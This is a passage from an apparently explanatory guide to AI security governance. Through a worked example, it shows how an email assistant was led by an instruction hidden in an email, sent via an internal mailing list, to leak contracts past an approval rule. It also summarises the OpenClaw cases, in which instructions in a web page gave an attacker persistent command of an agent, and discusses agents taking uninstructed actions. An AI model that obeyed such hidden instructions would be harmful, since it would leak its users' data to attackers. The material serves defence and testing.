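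In May 2026 the public release of this code was still planned, as were plugins for Caldera, MITRE's program for automating attacks. The company's testers will probably have to write their own scripts, and they would have to adapt even a published chatbot playbook to deliver the attack by email. Playbooks also repeat an attack exactly, so they are better for retests than for imitating an attacker who learns from failure.

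If the testers try things without following the plan, they may still extract a contract. But the programmers will have trouble reproducing the attack, and if a later retest finds nothing, nobody will know whether the repair worked or the testers did something different.

### From a finding to a release decision

The attack works once, in week 4:

| Field | Finding F-03, linked to R-07 |
|---|---|
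| Result | 1 success in 20 attempts through the mailing list, none in 60 by other routes |
| Model | Followed the hidden instruction in 6 of the 20 attempts |
| Filter | Stopped 5 of those 6 |
| Approval rule | Let the remaining message out, because the list has an internal address |
| Severity | Critical |
| Access needed | An email account and the address of the list |
| Not tried | Attachments, languages other than English |

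The measured rate is 5 per cent, but the lines about the filter and the rule are more useful. Only one message reached the approval rule by this route, and the rule let it through, so of the two defences only the filter stopped anything. An attacker who found a wording that the filter didn't recognise could expect a rate closer to 6 in 20, or 30 per cent. If the report gave only the final figure, the programmers wouldn't see this and might improve the filter but leave the rule as it was.

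The risk committee doesn't need those details to see that the assistant has failed, since its limit was zero. It records its decision in week 5:

| Field | Decision on R-07 |
|---|---|
| Release | Summaries only, with document search and sending switched off |
| Reason | F-03 exceeds the limit |
| Condition for full release | The approval rule passes a retest |
| Remaining risk | An employee approves a malicious message: 2 of 40 in the test |
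| Accepted by | Chair of the committee, for six months from full release |

The remaining risk is easy to miss because the limit forbids only unapproved messages. If an employee wrongly approves a message, it stays within the limit, but the company still loses the contract. The committee could have recorded only a pass, but it also wrote down the figure and a name. An investigator looking into a leak a year later can then tell that somebody knew about the risk and chose to take it, rather than overlooking it.

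### The changed control and the retest

The programmers repair the rule and record the change:

| Field | Approval rule, version 2 |
|---|---|
| Before | Held a message if one of its addresses was outside the company |
| Now | Looks up every member of a mailing list, including lists within lists, and holds the message if any member is outside or the lookup fails |
| Reason | F-03 |
| Related technique | AML.T0086 |
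| Side effect | Employees must approve messages to three more lists |

The "reason" field will matter most to future employees. Looking up every member slows the mail down, so a programmer who doesn't know about F-03 could remove the lookup.

The repair also adds messages to the queue, which may lead to more hurried approvals and so could increase the risk that the committee has just accepted. The figure of 2 in 40 comes from the old, shorter queue.

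For the retest in week 7, the testers first rerun the original emails, but a clean result would prove little. If the attack's true success rate were 5 per cent, there would be about a 36 per cent chance that all 20 attempts would fail even with the old, faulty rule. The testers therefore also switch off the filter so that more messages reach the rule.

| Retest | Result |
|---|---|
| Original attack, filter on | No successes in 20 attempts |
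| Original attack, filter off | The model obeyed in 29 of 100 attempts, and the rule held all 29 messages |
| Lists within lists, filter off | The rule held all 12 messages |
| Lookup service switched off | The rule held every message |
| Colleague's mailbox set to forward mail to a private address | The mail server refused to forward it |
| Employees' approvals with the longer queue | Not measured yet |

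The head of IT copies the results and version numbers into the "evidence" field of R-07 and asks the committee to approve the full release. The committee may reasonably want the last row filled in before it agrees. If nobody had written up the retest, the register would still list a failed control, or a colleague would have marked it "fixed" based only on what the programmers said.

### What goes back into the catalogues

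Demonstrated attacks can enter a catalogue quickly. MITRE (2026) investigated attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act on a user's computer and accounts without continuous supervision. On 9 February, MITRE reported four cases, dated from 25 January to 3 February, and matched them to ATLAS techniques and mitigations. In the latest case, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid an instruction in a web page. The instruction made the agent run a script, which added further instructions to the agent's future prompts so that an attacker could keep sending it commands.

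The investigation also produced seven new techniques. For some techniques, including one where an attacker turns off an agent's security features, MITRE listed the mitigation as "Still Under Investigation". A tester can use such an entry immediately, but it doesn't give programmers a fix.

The mailing-list flaw doesn't need a new technique entry, because AML.T0086 already covers theft by email. It could still make a useful case study for other builders whose approval rules treat internal addresses as safe. MITRE accepts case studies and runs a site for sharing incidents. The company could leave out its name and the exact wording of the emails, though its lawyers may prefer to send nothing. If every company sends nothing, the catalogues will mostly contain what researchers choose to publish. If the flaw is in a bought product, the company should report it to the supplier first, so the supplier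 can fix it before attackers read about it.

### What a crosswalk can and cannot tell you

The company's customers and auditors won't all use the same vocabulary. A bank may ask about ISO controls while the testers talk about ATLAS techniques. A crosswalk, a table that links the entries of one framework or catalogue to those of another, helps translate between them.

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, published on 1 September 2026, links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, the EU AI Act and documents from NIST and ISO. An earlier version, described on Pkg Stats' *GenAI Security Crosswalk* page, covered 17 frameworks. OWASP suggests using the crosswalk to find relevant controls and assess gaps in coverage. It also saves a team from describing the same approval rule from scratch for every questionnaire. Maintaining it is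 a lot of work, because there are 1,275 possible pairs of vulnerability and framework, and a new edition of any document can break some of the links.

A link in a crosswalk is not proof of protection. Suppose a crosswalk links Excessive Agency to a control that requires human approval of risky actions. The company may have adopted the framework that contains this control but never built it, or built only a weak version. In week 3, this company could truthfully have said that it had an approval rule, but nobody had tested the rule, and anyone with a mailing list could have got round it. The crosswalk would look the same in all these situations, because it links descriptions of controls and holds no information about the company's software.

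MITRE has tried to measure a similar problem in ordinary computer security. Companies often colour an ATT&CK technique green on a chart if they have any rule for detecting it. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Antonia Feffer (2026) instead counts how many methods of carrying out the technique the rules can observe. For example, an attacker who wants Windows to run a program at a set time can use PowerShell, edit the registry or type a command, among other methods. If there are eight known methods and the rules detect two, coverage is 2 out of 8, even though the technique is green on the chart. Feffer also scores how hard each signal is to evade and how well it separates attacks from normal activity.

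The same counting would have helped the email company. Its plan named four routes out, and the rule covered three of them. But no one can be certain that the list of routes is complete, so 3 out of 4 describes coverage of the known routes only.

People who publish mappings often acknowledge the mappings' limits. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* warns that a listed crosswalk does not imply that either document fully covers the other. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, describes one mapping from its controls to detection rules as "one-way and lossy" because the rules detect things adjacent to a control's purpose. In its table for NIST AI 600-1, the Secure Controls Framework marks one row, on factors such as whether a system introduces significant new security vulnerabilities, "No applicable SCF control". That entry is more useful than a forced match because readers can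 see that there is work to do.

Language models now produce some mappings. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* warns that a model can invent a category that isn't in the framework. A program can catch this by checking every category against the official list. To find errors of judgement, the article suggests comparing the model's choices with people's on a sample of perhaps 20 to 30 controls.

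The company can make any crosswalk safer by adding its own columns for where each control runs, when someone last tested it and what happened. Most of the cells will be empty at first.

### How fast each part changes

The documents and the system they describe change at very different speeds:

| What changes | Usual pace | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Governance frameworks | Years | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is still at version 1.0, from January 2023 |
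| OWASP list for LLM applications | About a year | Editions for 2023/24, 2025 and 2026 |
| ATT&CK | About six months | Major releases each April and October |
| ATLAS | A month | Monthly releases, announced in spring 2026 |
| The email assistant | Days or weeks | New model, new tool, edited instructions |

MITRE has only recently begun updating ATLAS at its current pace. Its update log lists updates in 18 separate months between June 2021 and October 2025, with a seven-month gap in 2024. ATT&CK has been updated more regularly, according to MITRE's *Version History*.

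An annual review would therefore skip about eleven ATLAS releases, but repeating every test each month would waste most of the testers' time, since few new entries will concern an email assistant. It makes more sense to base reviews on what has changed. The result in F-03 holds for one model, one version of the software, a particular set of inputs and tools, and the attacks the testers knew about. If any of these changes, the company needs to retest whatever the change could affect. The limit in R-07 depends on which files the assistant can reach, how bad a leak would be, what the law and customers require, and who is responsible. A change in any of those calls for a policy review.

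| Event | Retest | Policy review |
|---|---|---|
| The developer replaces the model | Rerun the stored attacks and try new ones | Only if results get worse |
| The assistant gets a new tool, data source or memory | Test the new routes | Yes, if a new kind of harm becomes possible |
| The programmers change the approval rule or filter | Test that control alone and with the others | No |
| A new ATLAS or OWASP entry fits the assistant | Test that entry | Only if it exposes a harm missing from the register |
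| Somebody steals a file, or nearly does | Reproduce the attack | Yes |
| Employees approve almost everything in the queue | Plant malicious messages and count approvals | Yes, because the committee accepted a measured risk |
| The company starts using the assistant to screen CVs | Test the new use | Yes, before it starts |
| A law or customer contract changes | Only if it demands new evidence | Yes |
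| The acceptance of the remaining risk expires | Repeat a sample | Yes |

Changes of model are the hardest to catch, because the model's developer makes them. FINOS lists a control called Model Version Pinning, which locks an application to a tested version of a model. This lets the company test a new version before switching to it, whereas an unpinned assistant may start behaving differently with no change to the company's own code. Developers eventually retire old versions, so the company will still need to retest, but pinning gives it time to do so.

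### Whether there are really three layers

Governance, threat knowledge and testing overlap in the records above. MITRE recommends mitigations in ATLAS, which sounds like a framework's job. The UK code requires security tests, and FINOS includes a red-teaming programme among its controls. The testers used a pass mark that the committee had approved, and their rules of engagement were themselves a small piece of governance.

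The three-layer picture is therefore more useful for sorting the questions somebody has to answer than for sorting documents. MITRE can recommend human approval for an agent's actions, but it can't decide whether this company should make its staff approve messages to three more mailing lists. FINOS can require a red-teaming programme, but a company learns nothing about its assistant from the programme until the testers start work.

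A lot of useful work also skips part of the circle that the picture suggests, from framework to catalogue to red team and back. No catalogue entry mentions this company's mailing lists. The testers found the flaw by asking how the approval rule identifies an address as internal, and the finding went straight to the committee and the programmers. If they had only worked through the ATLAS techniques, using ordinary outside addresses, the assistant would have passed.

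### One scheme or several

Information can be lost each time a finding passes between frameworks, catalogues and red teams, which raises the question of whether one scheme could replace them all. Three proposals try to join them in different ways.

In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) propose a single classification for attacks on AI, harmful content and supply-chain threats. The classification has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques, 112 sub-techniques and 25 categories of harmful content. They argue that attackers work across these areas, for instance by using prompt injection to get past a content filter and steal data at the same time, while each existing catalogue covers only part of the problem. A shared classification would also let testers, managers and incident teams describe an event in the same words.

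Cisco's comparison with rival schemes is less convincing. It gives Cisco's framework a "Yes" in all seven rows and MITRE's ATLAS a "No" for multi-agent systems and tools. But according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, MITRE had added 14 agent-focused techniques to ATLAS in October 2025, two months before Cisco's report. Some of them describe how an attacker misuses an agent's tools.

The scheme is also incomplete. Chang and colleagues say they have not yet comprehensively mapped its objectives to controls, which is the link the email company would most need. They leave out procedures, the exact steps and tools of an attack, because these change too fast to catalogue. They also list each technique under only one objective, although they acknowledge that many serve several. Detection evasion, for example, is listed under supply-chain compromise but helps with nearly every other objective.

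*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) addresses the problem that engineers talk about attacks, while boards and lawyers need to know about money and liability. It sorts 53 threats into nine domains and links each domain to kinds of loss, such as legal costs or damage to reputation. The taxonomy is meant to provide inputs for simulations that estimate how much a company could lose.

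The complaint is fair. "AML.T0086" means nothing to most directors, but they would understand an entry that says the company may lose a contract. However, this taxonomy splits the theft from the email assistant across three domains, with prompt injection under Misuse, leakage of sensitive data under Privacy, and data exfiltration under IP Threat, so someone adding up the expected losses could count the same contract three times.

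Huwyler reports that all 133 incidents he reviewed fitted the taxonomy, with 61 per cent of them under Misuse. The perfect fit is weak evidence for the taxonomy, because its nine domains are broad enough to hold almost any incident. Misuse, for example, includes deepfakes as well as prompt injection. The paper also contradicts itself about which failures are most common. One section lists unreliable outputs and biases, while another puts misuse first and gives a low count for bias. The larger obstacle is the lack of data on how often attacks happen. The email company knows that one attempt in 20 worked in its test, but it doesn't know how many malicious emails it will receive, so a simulation would largely reflect the company's guess at that number, however precise the result looked.

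Huang and colleagues go furthest towards automation, using a program to turn their control scores into a rating for each ATLAS technique. Assessors who assign the same scores will get the same rating, and they can trace each rating to the evidence behind it. The researchers also proved mathematically that strengthening a control never makes a technique look more feasible in their system.

That proof covers the program's logic but not the hand-made mapping behind it, and the model leaves out attackers who adapt. An assessor given the email assistant's code in week 3 could have found an approval rule, seen that it was switched on and given it the top score. The assessor would have missed the mailing list unless the scoring instructions mentioned it. The method would be much better at detecting whether someone later switched the rule off, and it could check this after every software update,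 which would be impractical for any red team.

The strongest reason to keep the parts separate is that they have to change at different speeds. If a company wrote this month's attack techniques into its policy, the risk committee would have to meet whenever MITRE published a release. If it tied its tests to a policy that changes every few years, the testers would be using old attacks. Separation also lets people check one another, because the testers don't set the pass mark and the programmers don't judge their own fixes. A single tool that chose the threats, scored the controls and reported the remaining risk could make the same mistake at every stage, and its results would still appear consistent.

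Separate documents only work if people can get from one to the next, and the email company did this with a few cross-references. F-03 refers to R-07, and the changed rule refers to F-03 and AML.T0086. An auditor can therefore start from a line of code and find the harm it is meant to prevent, or start from the harm and find the last test. For a company with one security person and no register, Cisco's scheme could be a good place to begin, since a single imperfect list is easier to use than four documents nobody has time to read. That person would still need to add an owner and a limit to each risk, and get somebody else to run the test.

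## How to find the layer in which a security gap lies

The email company fixed the mailing-list flaw, but the same test report also listed the false bank details as a critical finding. Suppose nobody entered that finding in the risk register and the committee approved the full release anyway. Two months later, an employee asks the assistant for a supplier's account number and pays an invoice into a fraudster's account.

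Another red-team exercise would waste money, because the testers had already made this attack work in 9 of 100 attempts. The managers could instead find out what went wrong by answering five questions from the company's own records. A company can also use these questions to examine a failure that it fears but has not yet had.

### Five questions to ask in order

| Question | Record that proves a "yes" | Where a "no" points |
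|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the team know about this kind of attack? | A dated list of applicable techniques, with the catalogue release and a reason for each removal | Threat knowledge |
| 2. Did someone own the risk, with a stated limit and the power to act? | A register entry with the owner and limit, and a document that gives the owner authority to stop the system | Governance |
| 3. Had anyone built a control? | The code or settings of the live system | Engineering, or governance if nobody had asked for a control |
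| 4. Had testers attacked the deployed system and adapted to its defences? | A test report with versions, access, attempts and the changes made after failures | Testing |
| 5. Had someone repaired what the testers found? | A change linked to the finding, and a retest | Governance if nobody decided or paid, engineering if the repair didn't work |

The first "no" is usually the place to start, because the later answers tend to depend on it. For example, programmers rarely build a control against an attack that nobody has told them about. The reviewer should still ask all five questions, since a company can have several gaps at once.

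For the false bank details, the answer to the first question is yes, because the testers took the attack from an ATLAS case study. The answer to the second is no, because entry R-07 covers files that leave the company. The risk of a false answer to an employee therefore had no owner and no limit. This gap is in governance, and it explains why the control and the repair were also missing. The company should start by naming an owner, probably the head of finance, who could require staff to confirm new bank details by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. That control doesn't require any change to the AI system.

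The first question is easy to get wrong in hindsight, because someone can nearly always find a catalogue entry that fits the attack, which makes it look like one the team should have known about. The reviewer should compare the date MITRE published the technique with the date the team made its list. If MITRE published it first, the team missed it or wrongly removed it. If MITRE published it later, the team needed a reason to update the list and didn't have one. If nobody had published it, no catalogue would have helped, and the reviewer should ask whether tighter limits on the assistant would have contained the damage.

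The second question has three parts, and the power to act is the hardest to prove from a register. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), includes a sample table of emergency roles. The incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does the work, the legal team advises, and the communications team is kept informed. A head of IT who needs three signatures to switch the assistant off on a Saturday doesn't have the power to act, even if the register names them as the risk's owner.

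For the third question, a policy is not enough, because the software may not enforce it. A system plan, which records a system's assets, its controls, the people responsible for them and its connections to other systems, is better evidence. Mondaq's *Rethinking Risk Assessments For Tech Transactions And Mergers And Acquisitions* reports that NIST's June 2026 revision of its guide to these plans encourages organisations to collect this information automatically instead of relying on a document from one point in time. Even so, the reviewer should check the live settings for the control in question.

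A low success rate for a fixed list of prompts sent to the rented model isn't enough to justify a "yes" to the fourth question. Neither is a test run before the last change of model.

If the answer to the fifth question is no, the follow-up question is why. The programmers may have had no deadline, they may have tried a repair that failed, or the supplier may be the only one able to make the change. A ticket marked "closed" doesn't show which reason applies.

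### Gaps outside the three layers

A company can answer yes to all five questions and still lose a contract, because its limits allow some attacks to succeed and because new attacks appear. Other failures happen because the work needed to prevent them isn't part of any of the three layers.

Missing engineering is the simplest case. Suppose the mail software can give the assistant access only to a whole mailbox or to none of it. The head of IT wants a narrower permission, the committee has approved the money and the testers have demonstrated the danger, so another policy or test won't help. The company has to build the narrower permission, buy a different product or drop the feature.

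Monitoring determines whether anyone notices an attack. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sent red teams against two critical infrastructure organisations that had asked for the exercise. Bennet (2026), in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, reports that at the first, the attackers took over several workstations and moved on to other systems without the security staff noticing. At the second, the staff caught and isolated the first attempt. These exercises covered conventional networks, but they show how a company can measure its monitoring by running an attack without warning the people on watch and counting what they detect. The email company's testers work on a copy of the assistant, so the copy has to send its logs to the people on watch.

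AI systems make detection harder. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss prompt injections and unauthorised actions by agents. The company couldn't detect the theft of a contract from the mail log alone. It would have to connect the outgoing message with the stranger's email in the prompt, so it needs to record both.

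Incident response covers what staff do once they notice a problem. Switching off the assistant's server may not be enough if the assistant's passwords still work elsewhere, so staff also have to revoke them. They need to save the prompts and outputs before they change anything, because the model may respond differently next time. These records can contain confidential mail, and MeriTalk reports that the workshop's participants saw a tension between keeping such records and protecting the information in them. The company can reduce this tension by deciding in advance who may read the records and when to delete them.

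Staff may also fail to recognise an incident. Gartner analyst Craig Porter, quoted in TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, says companies have no shared definition of an AI incident. An employee who spots a wrong account number might report it to the help desk as a software error, and the security team would never hear of it.

NIST plans to revise its incident-response guide, SP 800-61r3, which dates from April 2025 and was written for cybersecurity incidents in general. Internal Report 8621 summarises the May 2026 workshop, which drew more than 400 participants, and sets out the next steps. According to MeriTalk, Part A of the revised guide would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. NIST is also considering changes to its log management guide and plans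 separate guidance on incidents involving agents. It has set no deadlines, so a company that needs a procedure this year should write its own.

The proposed division could be awkward in practice. A case of false bank details belongs in Part A if an attacker planted them and in Part B if the model invented them, but in the first hour the email company won't know which happened. Either way, it has to stop the payment, warn other staff and save the evidence, so one procedure for that hour would be safer than two.

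A company's contracts with its technology suppliers determine what it can learn from them. ExecutiveGov reports that the workshop's participants asked for audit rights, prompt notice of incidents and commitments to preserve evidence. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes that Australia waited 84 days for OpenAI to report one breach. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days could not investigate a breach reported that late. The article also recommends relying on logs from the systems an agent acts on and treating the agent's own account of its actions only as a claim. For the email assistant, this means keeping the mail server's log where the assistant can't alter it.

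### Symptoms and common misdiagnoses

Reviewers often see a symptom before they have any records. The table lists the most likely cause of each symptom and a quick way to check it.

| Symptom | Likely gap | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The same finding appears in successive reports | Governance | Whether anyone had a deadline and a budget for the repair |
| Tests repeat one type of attack | Threat knowledge | Whether the testers chose attacks from a description of the system or from last year's plan |
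| The risk register is complete but has no test results | Testing | The latest test report for the most harmful risk |
| Every test passes | Testing | Whether the testers can find a weakness that someone has planted |
| Staff first hear of a well-known technique from a customer | Threat knowledge | Who reads new catalogue releases |
| A control exists in the policy but not in the software | Engineering | Whether anyone assigned the work to a programmer |
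| A repaired flaw returns after a model change | Testing or supplier terms | Whether the supplier gave notice and whether anyone reran the old attacks |
| An outsider discovers the leak | Monitoring | Whether the logs contained signs that nobody saw |
| Staff know that the assistant is misbehaving, but it keeps running | Incident response | Who may switch it off, and whether they have ever practised |
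| Nobody can obtain the supplier's logs | Supplier terms | What the contract requires |

Each symptom can have another cause. A finding may recur because nobody can remove it, as with prompt injection. The next report will then still show the model following some hidden instructions, and the reviewer should ask whether those instructions can do less harm than before. If they can do just as much harm and nobody has formally accepted the risk, the gap is in governance after all.

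People often blame the model for a fault in the software around it. After the mailing-list attack, for example, a manager might conclude that the company should rent a better model. A more resistant model would have followed fewer hidden instructions, but the flaw in the approval rule would have remained.

Managers can also blame the employee who clicked "approve", even though the committee had accepted that risk. If approvals get worse, training may help a little, but shortening the queue or showing the recipient's address more clearly will probably help more.

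A lack of recorded incidents is not a good reason to believe that a company's defences work unless someone has shown that the company would notice an attack. After a new attack makes the news, managers may buy a threat intelligence subscription when weaknesses the company has already found but not fixed would let in much older attacks.

### Counting how far each risk gets

When a company has too many risks to discuss one by one, counting them shows where they get stuck. In this invented count, each line after the first is a subset of the line above it.

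| Stage | Entries | Drop from the previous stage | What the drop means |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the catalogues | 120 | – | – |
| Applicable to the company's systems | 50 | 70 | Ordinary filtering, if the team recorded its reasons |
| In the risk register | 46 | 4 | The team knew, but nobody told the register's owner |
| Owned | 40 | 6 | Governance |
| With a control | 34 | 6 | Engineering, unless someone accepted the risk |
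| Tested | 10 | 24 | Testing |
| Failed the test | 4 | 6 | These six passed |
| Repaired | 1 | 3 | Governance, if nobody decided on a repair |

The largest drop in the table, from 120 to 50, isn't a security gap, because those 70 attacks don't apply to the company's systems. Among the 50 attacks that do apply, the largest drop is from 34 controls to 10 tests, so testing is the weakest stage by count.

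Four of the ten tested controls failed. If the 24 untested controls failed at the same rate, about ten would not work (24 × 0.4 = 9.6). The true number could be lower if the testers began with the controls they trusted least, or higher if they began with the easiest tests.

The company already knows about the three unrepaired failures, has owners for them and has the steps to reproduce them. If it lacks a decision, a deadline or the money to repair them, the gap is in governance, and more testing would only add to the list of unrepaired failures.

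A dashboard for this company could report controls for 34 of 50 risks, or 68 per cent. But only seven of the 50 risks, or 14 per cent, have a control with any evidence that it works. Six of those controls passed testing and one was repaired. The seven count only if the testers adapted their attacks and retested the repaired control.

The count treats every entry as equal, although a stolen contract matters more than an expensive summary. The reviewer can correct for this by giving each entry a weight for possible harm. Suppose minor harm counts as 1, serious harm as 10 and severe harm as 100:

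| Gap | Minor | Serious | Severe | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from the register | 3 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| No owner | 5 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| No control | 4 | 2 | 0 | 24 |
| Untested control | 20 | 3 | 1 | 150 |
| Failed and unrepaired | 0 | 1 | 2 | 210 |

The three known failures now score higher than the 24 untested controls. The difference is larger than the totals suggest, because some of the untested controls probably work. Multiplying their total of 150 points by the 40 per cent failure rate reduces it to 60. One severe entry accounts for 100 of the 150 points, so testing that control first would resolve more of the total than testing the other 23.

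The weights are a judgement, and the order can depend on them. If severe harm counted as 30, the untested controls would score 80 and the known failures 70 before any allowance for controls that work. A reviewer should try several sets of weights and be suspicious of a conclusion that holds for only one.

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) offers a more elaborate scoring method. It sorts AI failures into 29 groups, drawing on more than 1,200 recorded incidents. It combines likelihood and impact through an exponential function that reflects aversion to risk, then adjusts the score for factors such as where the system runs and how exposed it is. These adjustments are useful because the same flaw can matter more in one system than another. But the email company would still have to guess the likelihood, as it would with Huwyler's simulations.

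### The AI Defense Matrix

The count covers only attacks that somebody has listed. A map of the system's parts can reveal gaps that the list missed. Zeltser and Yu, in *The AI Defense Matrix*, provide one as a grid of 48 cells. The columns are the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and the rows are eight classes of asset:

- AI-workload platforms, such as the servers that run models
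- AI orchestration tools, which include agent software, plugins and standing instructions
- AI-generated code
- AI gateways and routers, which carry traffic to and from AI services
- AI models
- Training data
- Runtime AI data, such as prompts and retrieved documents
- AI agent identities, including their passwords and permissions

An asset gets a row only if defending it requires something ordinary security doesn't provide. Two assets share a row if the same team defends both with the same tools. The reviewer marks each cell as covered, partial or absent, starting with Govern.

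Incoming emails belong under runtime AI data. The email company's marks for that row might be:

| Function | What belongs in the cell | What the company has | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies for prompts, retrieval and stored history | A limit on outgoing messages but none on false answers | Partial |
| Identify | A list of the sources the assistant can retrieve | A complete list | Covered |
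| Protect | Defences against injection and poisoned documents | A filter and restricted permissions | Partial |
| Detect | Alerts for odd prompts and leaks | Nothing | Absent |
| Respond | Ways to end a session and isolate a source | Nothing | Absent |
| Recover | Restoring and re-indexing the stored data | Backups that nobody has tried to restore | Partial |

The two absent cells are in monitoring and incident response, which the five questions barely cover. The matrix works best for finding gaps of this kind.

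The grid is less useful for judging whether a defence works, because a team can mark a cell "covered" as soon as it has a product or process for it. Testing has no column of its own. Zeltser, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, gives prompt-injection testing as an example of what belongs in the Detect cell for orchestration tools. A company could therefore mark most of the grid "covered" with very little testing.

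The grid is also still changing. In the same article, Zeltser says he and Yu are "not certain" that they grouped the eight classes correctly, and asks security leaders for feedback. In Zeltser's later *Making Sense of Security for AI*, "AI Gateways and Routers" has become "AI Traffic". The links to other catalogues need checking too. The matrix lists unsafe handling of a model's output as LLM02 in one row and LLM05 in others, apparently because it mixes two editions of OWASP's list.

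A separate catalogue places security products in the cells they serve. Zeltser counts 239 products, spread unevenly across the grid. A cell with many products shows where vendors see a market, which may have little to do with the buyer's largest gap. The catalogue also leaves out controls that aren't products, such as the finance department's phone call to the supplier.

### OWASP's maturity framework and RAID-AI

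OWASP's Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, published on 3 June 2026, compares what a company deploys with how well it governs it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* lists six kinds of deployment:

- AT0: tools that staff use without approval
- AT1: assistants that a vendor fully controls
- AT2: AI platforms that use the company's data but can't run arbitrary code
- AT3: agents that staff assemble without programming
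- AT4: agents that write and run code
- AT5: agents that the company builds itself

Governance has four levels. At level 0, nobody has recognised the risks specific to agents. At level 1, the company runs pilots without defined limits. Level 2 requires formal policies, a named owner, human approval for high-impact decisions and periodic monitoring. Level 3 adds continuous monitoring, rules that software enforces and a way to halt agents.

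The email assistant is AT5 because the company built it, and its governance is roughly at level 2. The company then looks up that combination in a table of green, yellow and red cells. Co-author Ariel Fogel advises against operating in the red cells. A company in a red cell can invest in controls designed for agents, or reduce the agent's permissions until the existing controls are sufficient. The committee chose the second option when it first released the assistant with only its summaries switched on.

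This choice is the most useful part of the model because it gives managers something they can do while they wait for better controls. The deployment numbers are a poor measure of danger, since the email assistant ranks above a code-running agent that could do far more damage on an employee's computer.

RAID-AI, the Ransomware Assessment and Incident Defense Framework for AI Systems, is a narrower tool that assesses how ready a company's AI systems are for ransomware attacks, in which attackers lock or steal data and demand money. Behnaz Karimi and Yuvaraj Govindarajulu, who also lead an OWASP project to list the components of AI systems, built the tool, which is free and online. According to Infosecurity Magazine, users rate their own controls from 0 to 5, including general measures such as recovery and controls for AI-specific areas such as data and tools. The tool links controls to the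 Cybersecurity Framework and attacks to ATT&CK, ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy.

RAID-AI would prompt the email company to consider how staff would work if someone locked the document store, which the company's tests didn't cover. It would help less with a forged email, and Karimi hasn't yet built the version she plans for agents. The tool doesn't connect to the company's systems, which protects confidential data but also means nobody checks the ratings.

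### The limits of self-assessment

All these aids depend on people judging their own work. In the blog post *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, Saleme complains that OWASP's model doesn't cover who validated the level a company claims. The same objection applies to the matrix and RAID-AI. A manager who wants to launch has a reason to choose the higher level, and even an honest manager may not know that a control has stopped working.

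SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026) addresses this more fully than most. It has 15 questions in three groups: protecting AI systems, using AI for security, and governing AI. A company that can describe a practice but can't point to a document, policy or metric may claim no more than stage 2 of 5. The overall stage can't be more than one above either the governance stage or the lowest group's stage. With equal weights, a company at stages 5, 5 and 2 would average 4, but these limits reduce its overall stage to 3.

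These rules prevent strong results in one area from hiding a serious weakness in another, but they don't show whether the documents are accurate. The question on adversarial testing gives credit for a dedicated red team and automated tests, but none of its levels requires fixing the failures they find, so a company with three known, unrepaired failures could still score well. High scores in the group of questions on using AI for security can also raise the average without making the email assistant any harder to attack.

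No published study appears to compare self-assessed maturity with later breaches. A self-assessed score is still useful for starting a discussion, and for tracking one company over time if the same people apply the same standards, but it is poor evidence for a customer or a board.

A spot check makes the ratings more reliable. Someone from outside the team picks a few of the highest ratings, asks to see the record behind each, and watches one of the controls work. If a test message gets past the approval rule, the reviewer should doubt the other ratings too.

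### What to repair first

The right order depends on what an organisation can change and how many systems it has. Any organisation with a known, severe failure should first limit the damage, for example by switching off the affected feature, and then look for deeper causes.

A small deployer with one bought assistant and no security team should start by deciding who can switch it off, and have that person try it. Next, it should remove every permission the assistant doesn't need, because this takes little effort and works even against attacks nobody has listed. It should then ask the supplier for notice of incidents and model changes, access to logs, and recent test results. A good question at this point, from a SANS Institute checklist, is whether the company knows whom to call, what to request and what it owes its customers if a supplier's internal test breaches its systems. After that,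 the company should spend a day testing for the worst possible harm, which will be more useful than a maturity score, and leave the full ATLAS matrix for later.

A large enterprise probably has AI systems its security team doesn't know about, so it needs an inventory before it can assign owners. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends preparing by listing the accounts and keys that software uses, mapping how data moves, documenting how the system fails, and drawing up a decision tree for containing an incident. The enterprise should then assign an owner and a limit to each system that could do severe harm, and fix its backlog of findings. Only then should it expand its red-teaming, starting with the untested controls it relies on most. It also needs joint exercises, because the people who run the model, the mail server and the legal department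 may never have worked together.

For a model developer, containment comes first because an experimental agent can cause harm before any customer uses it. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA recommends giving agents as little access as possible and limiting their network connections to an approved list. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that developers should test their monitors as well as their agents, bring in outside auditors, and start or resume work only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. After a shutdown, they should check the monitoring, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms before restarting the agents.

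Developers then have to deal with attacks on the models they sell. The October guidance covers these attacks only in part, because it concentrates on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance treats an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because the attacker instructed it. A developer that planned its response only to control incidents could have no procedure for the attack that most threatens the email company. The developer should add one, test each new model with attackers who adapt, and tell customers when a change makes their old test results unreliable.

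## Three security failures and where their gaps lay

The email company could answer the five diagnostic questions because it kept every record. Outsiders who study a real failure usually have only an advisory, some press coverage and whatever the company chose to publish. They can use these to rule out some explanations, but they can seldom prove the one that remains.

### EchoLeak

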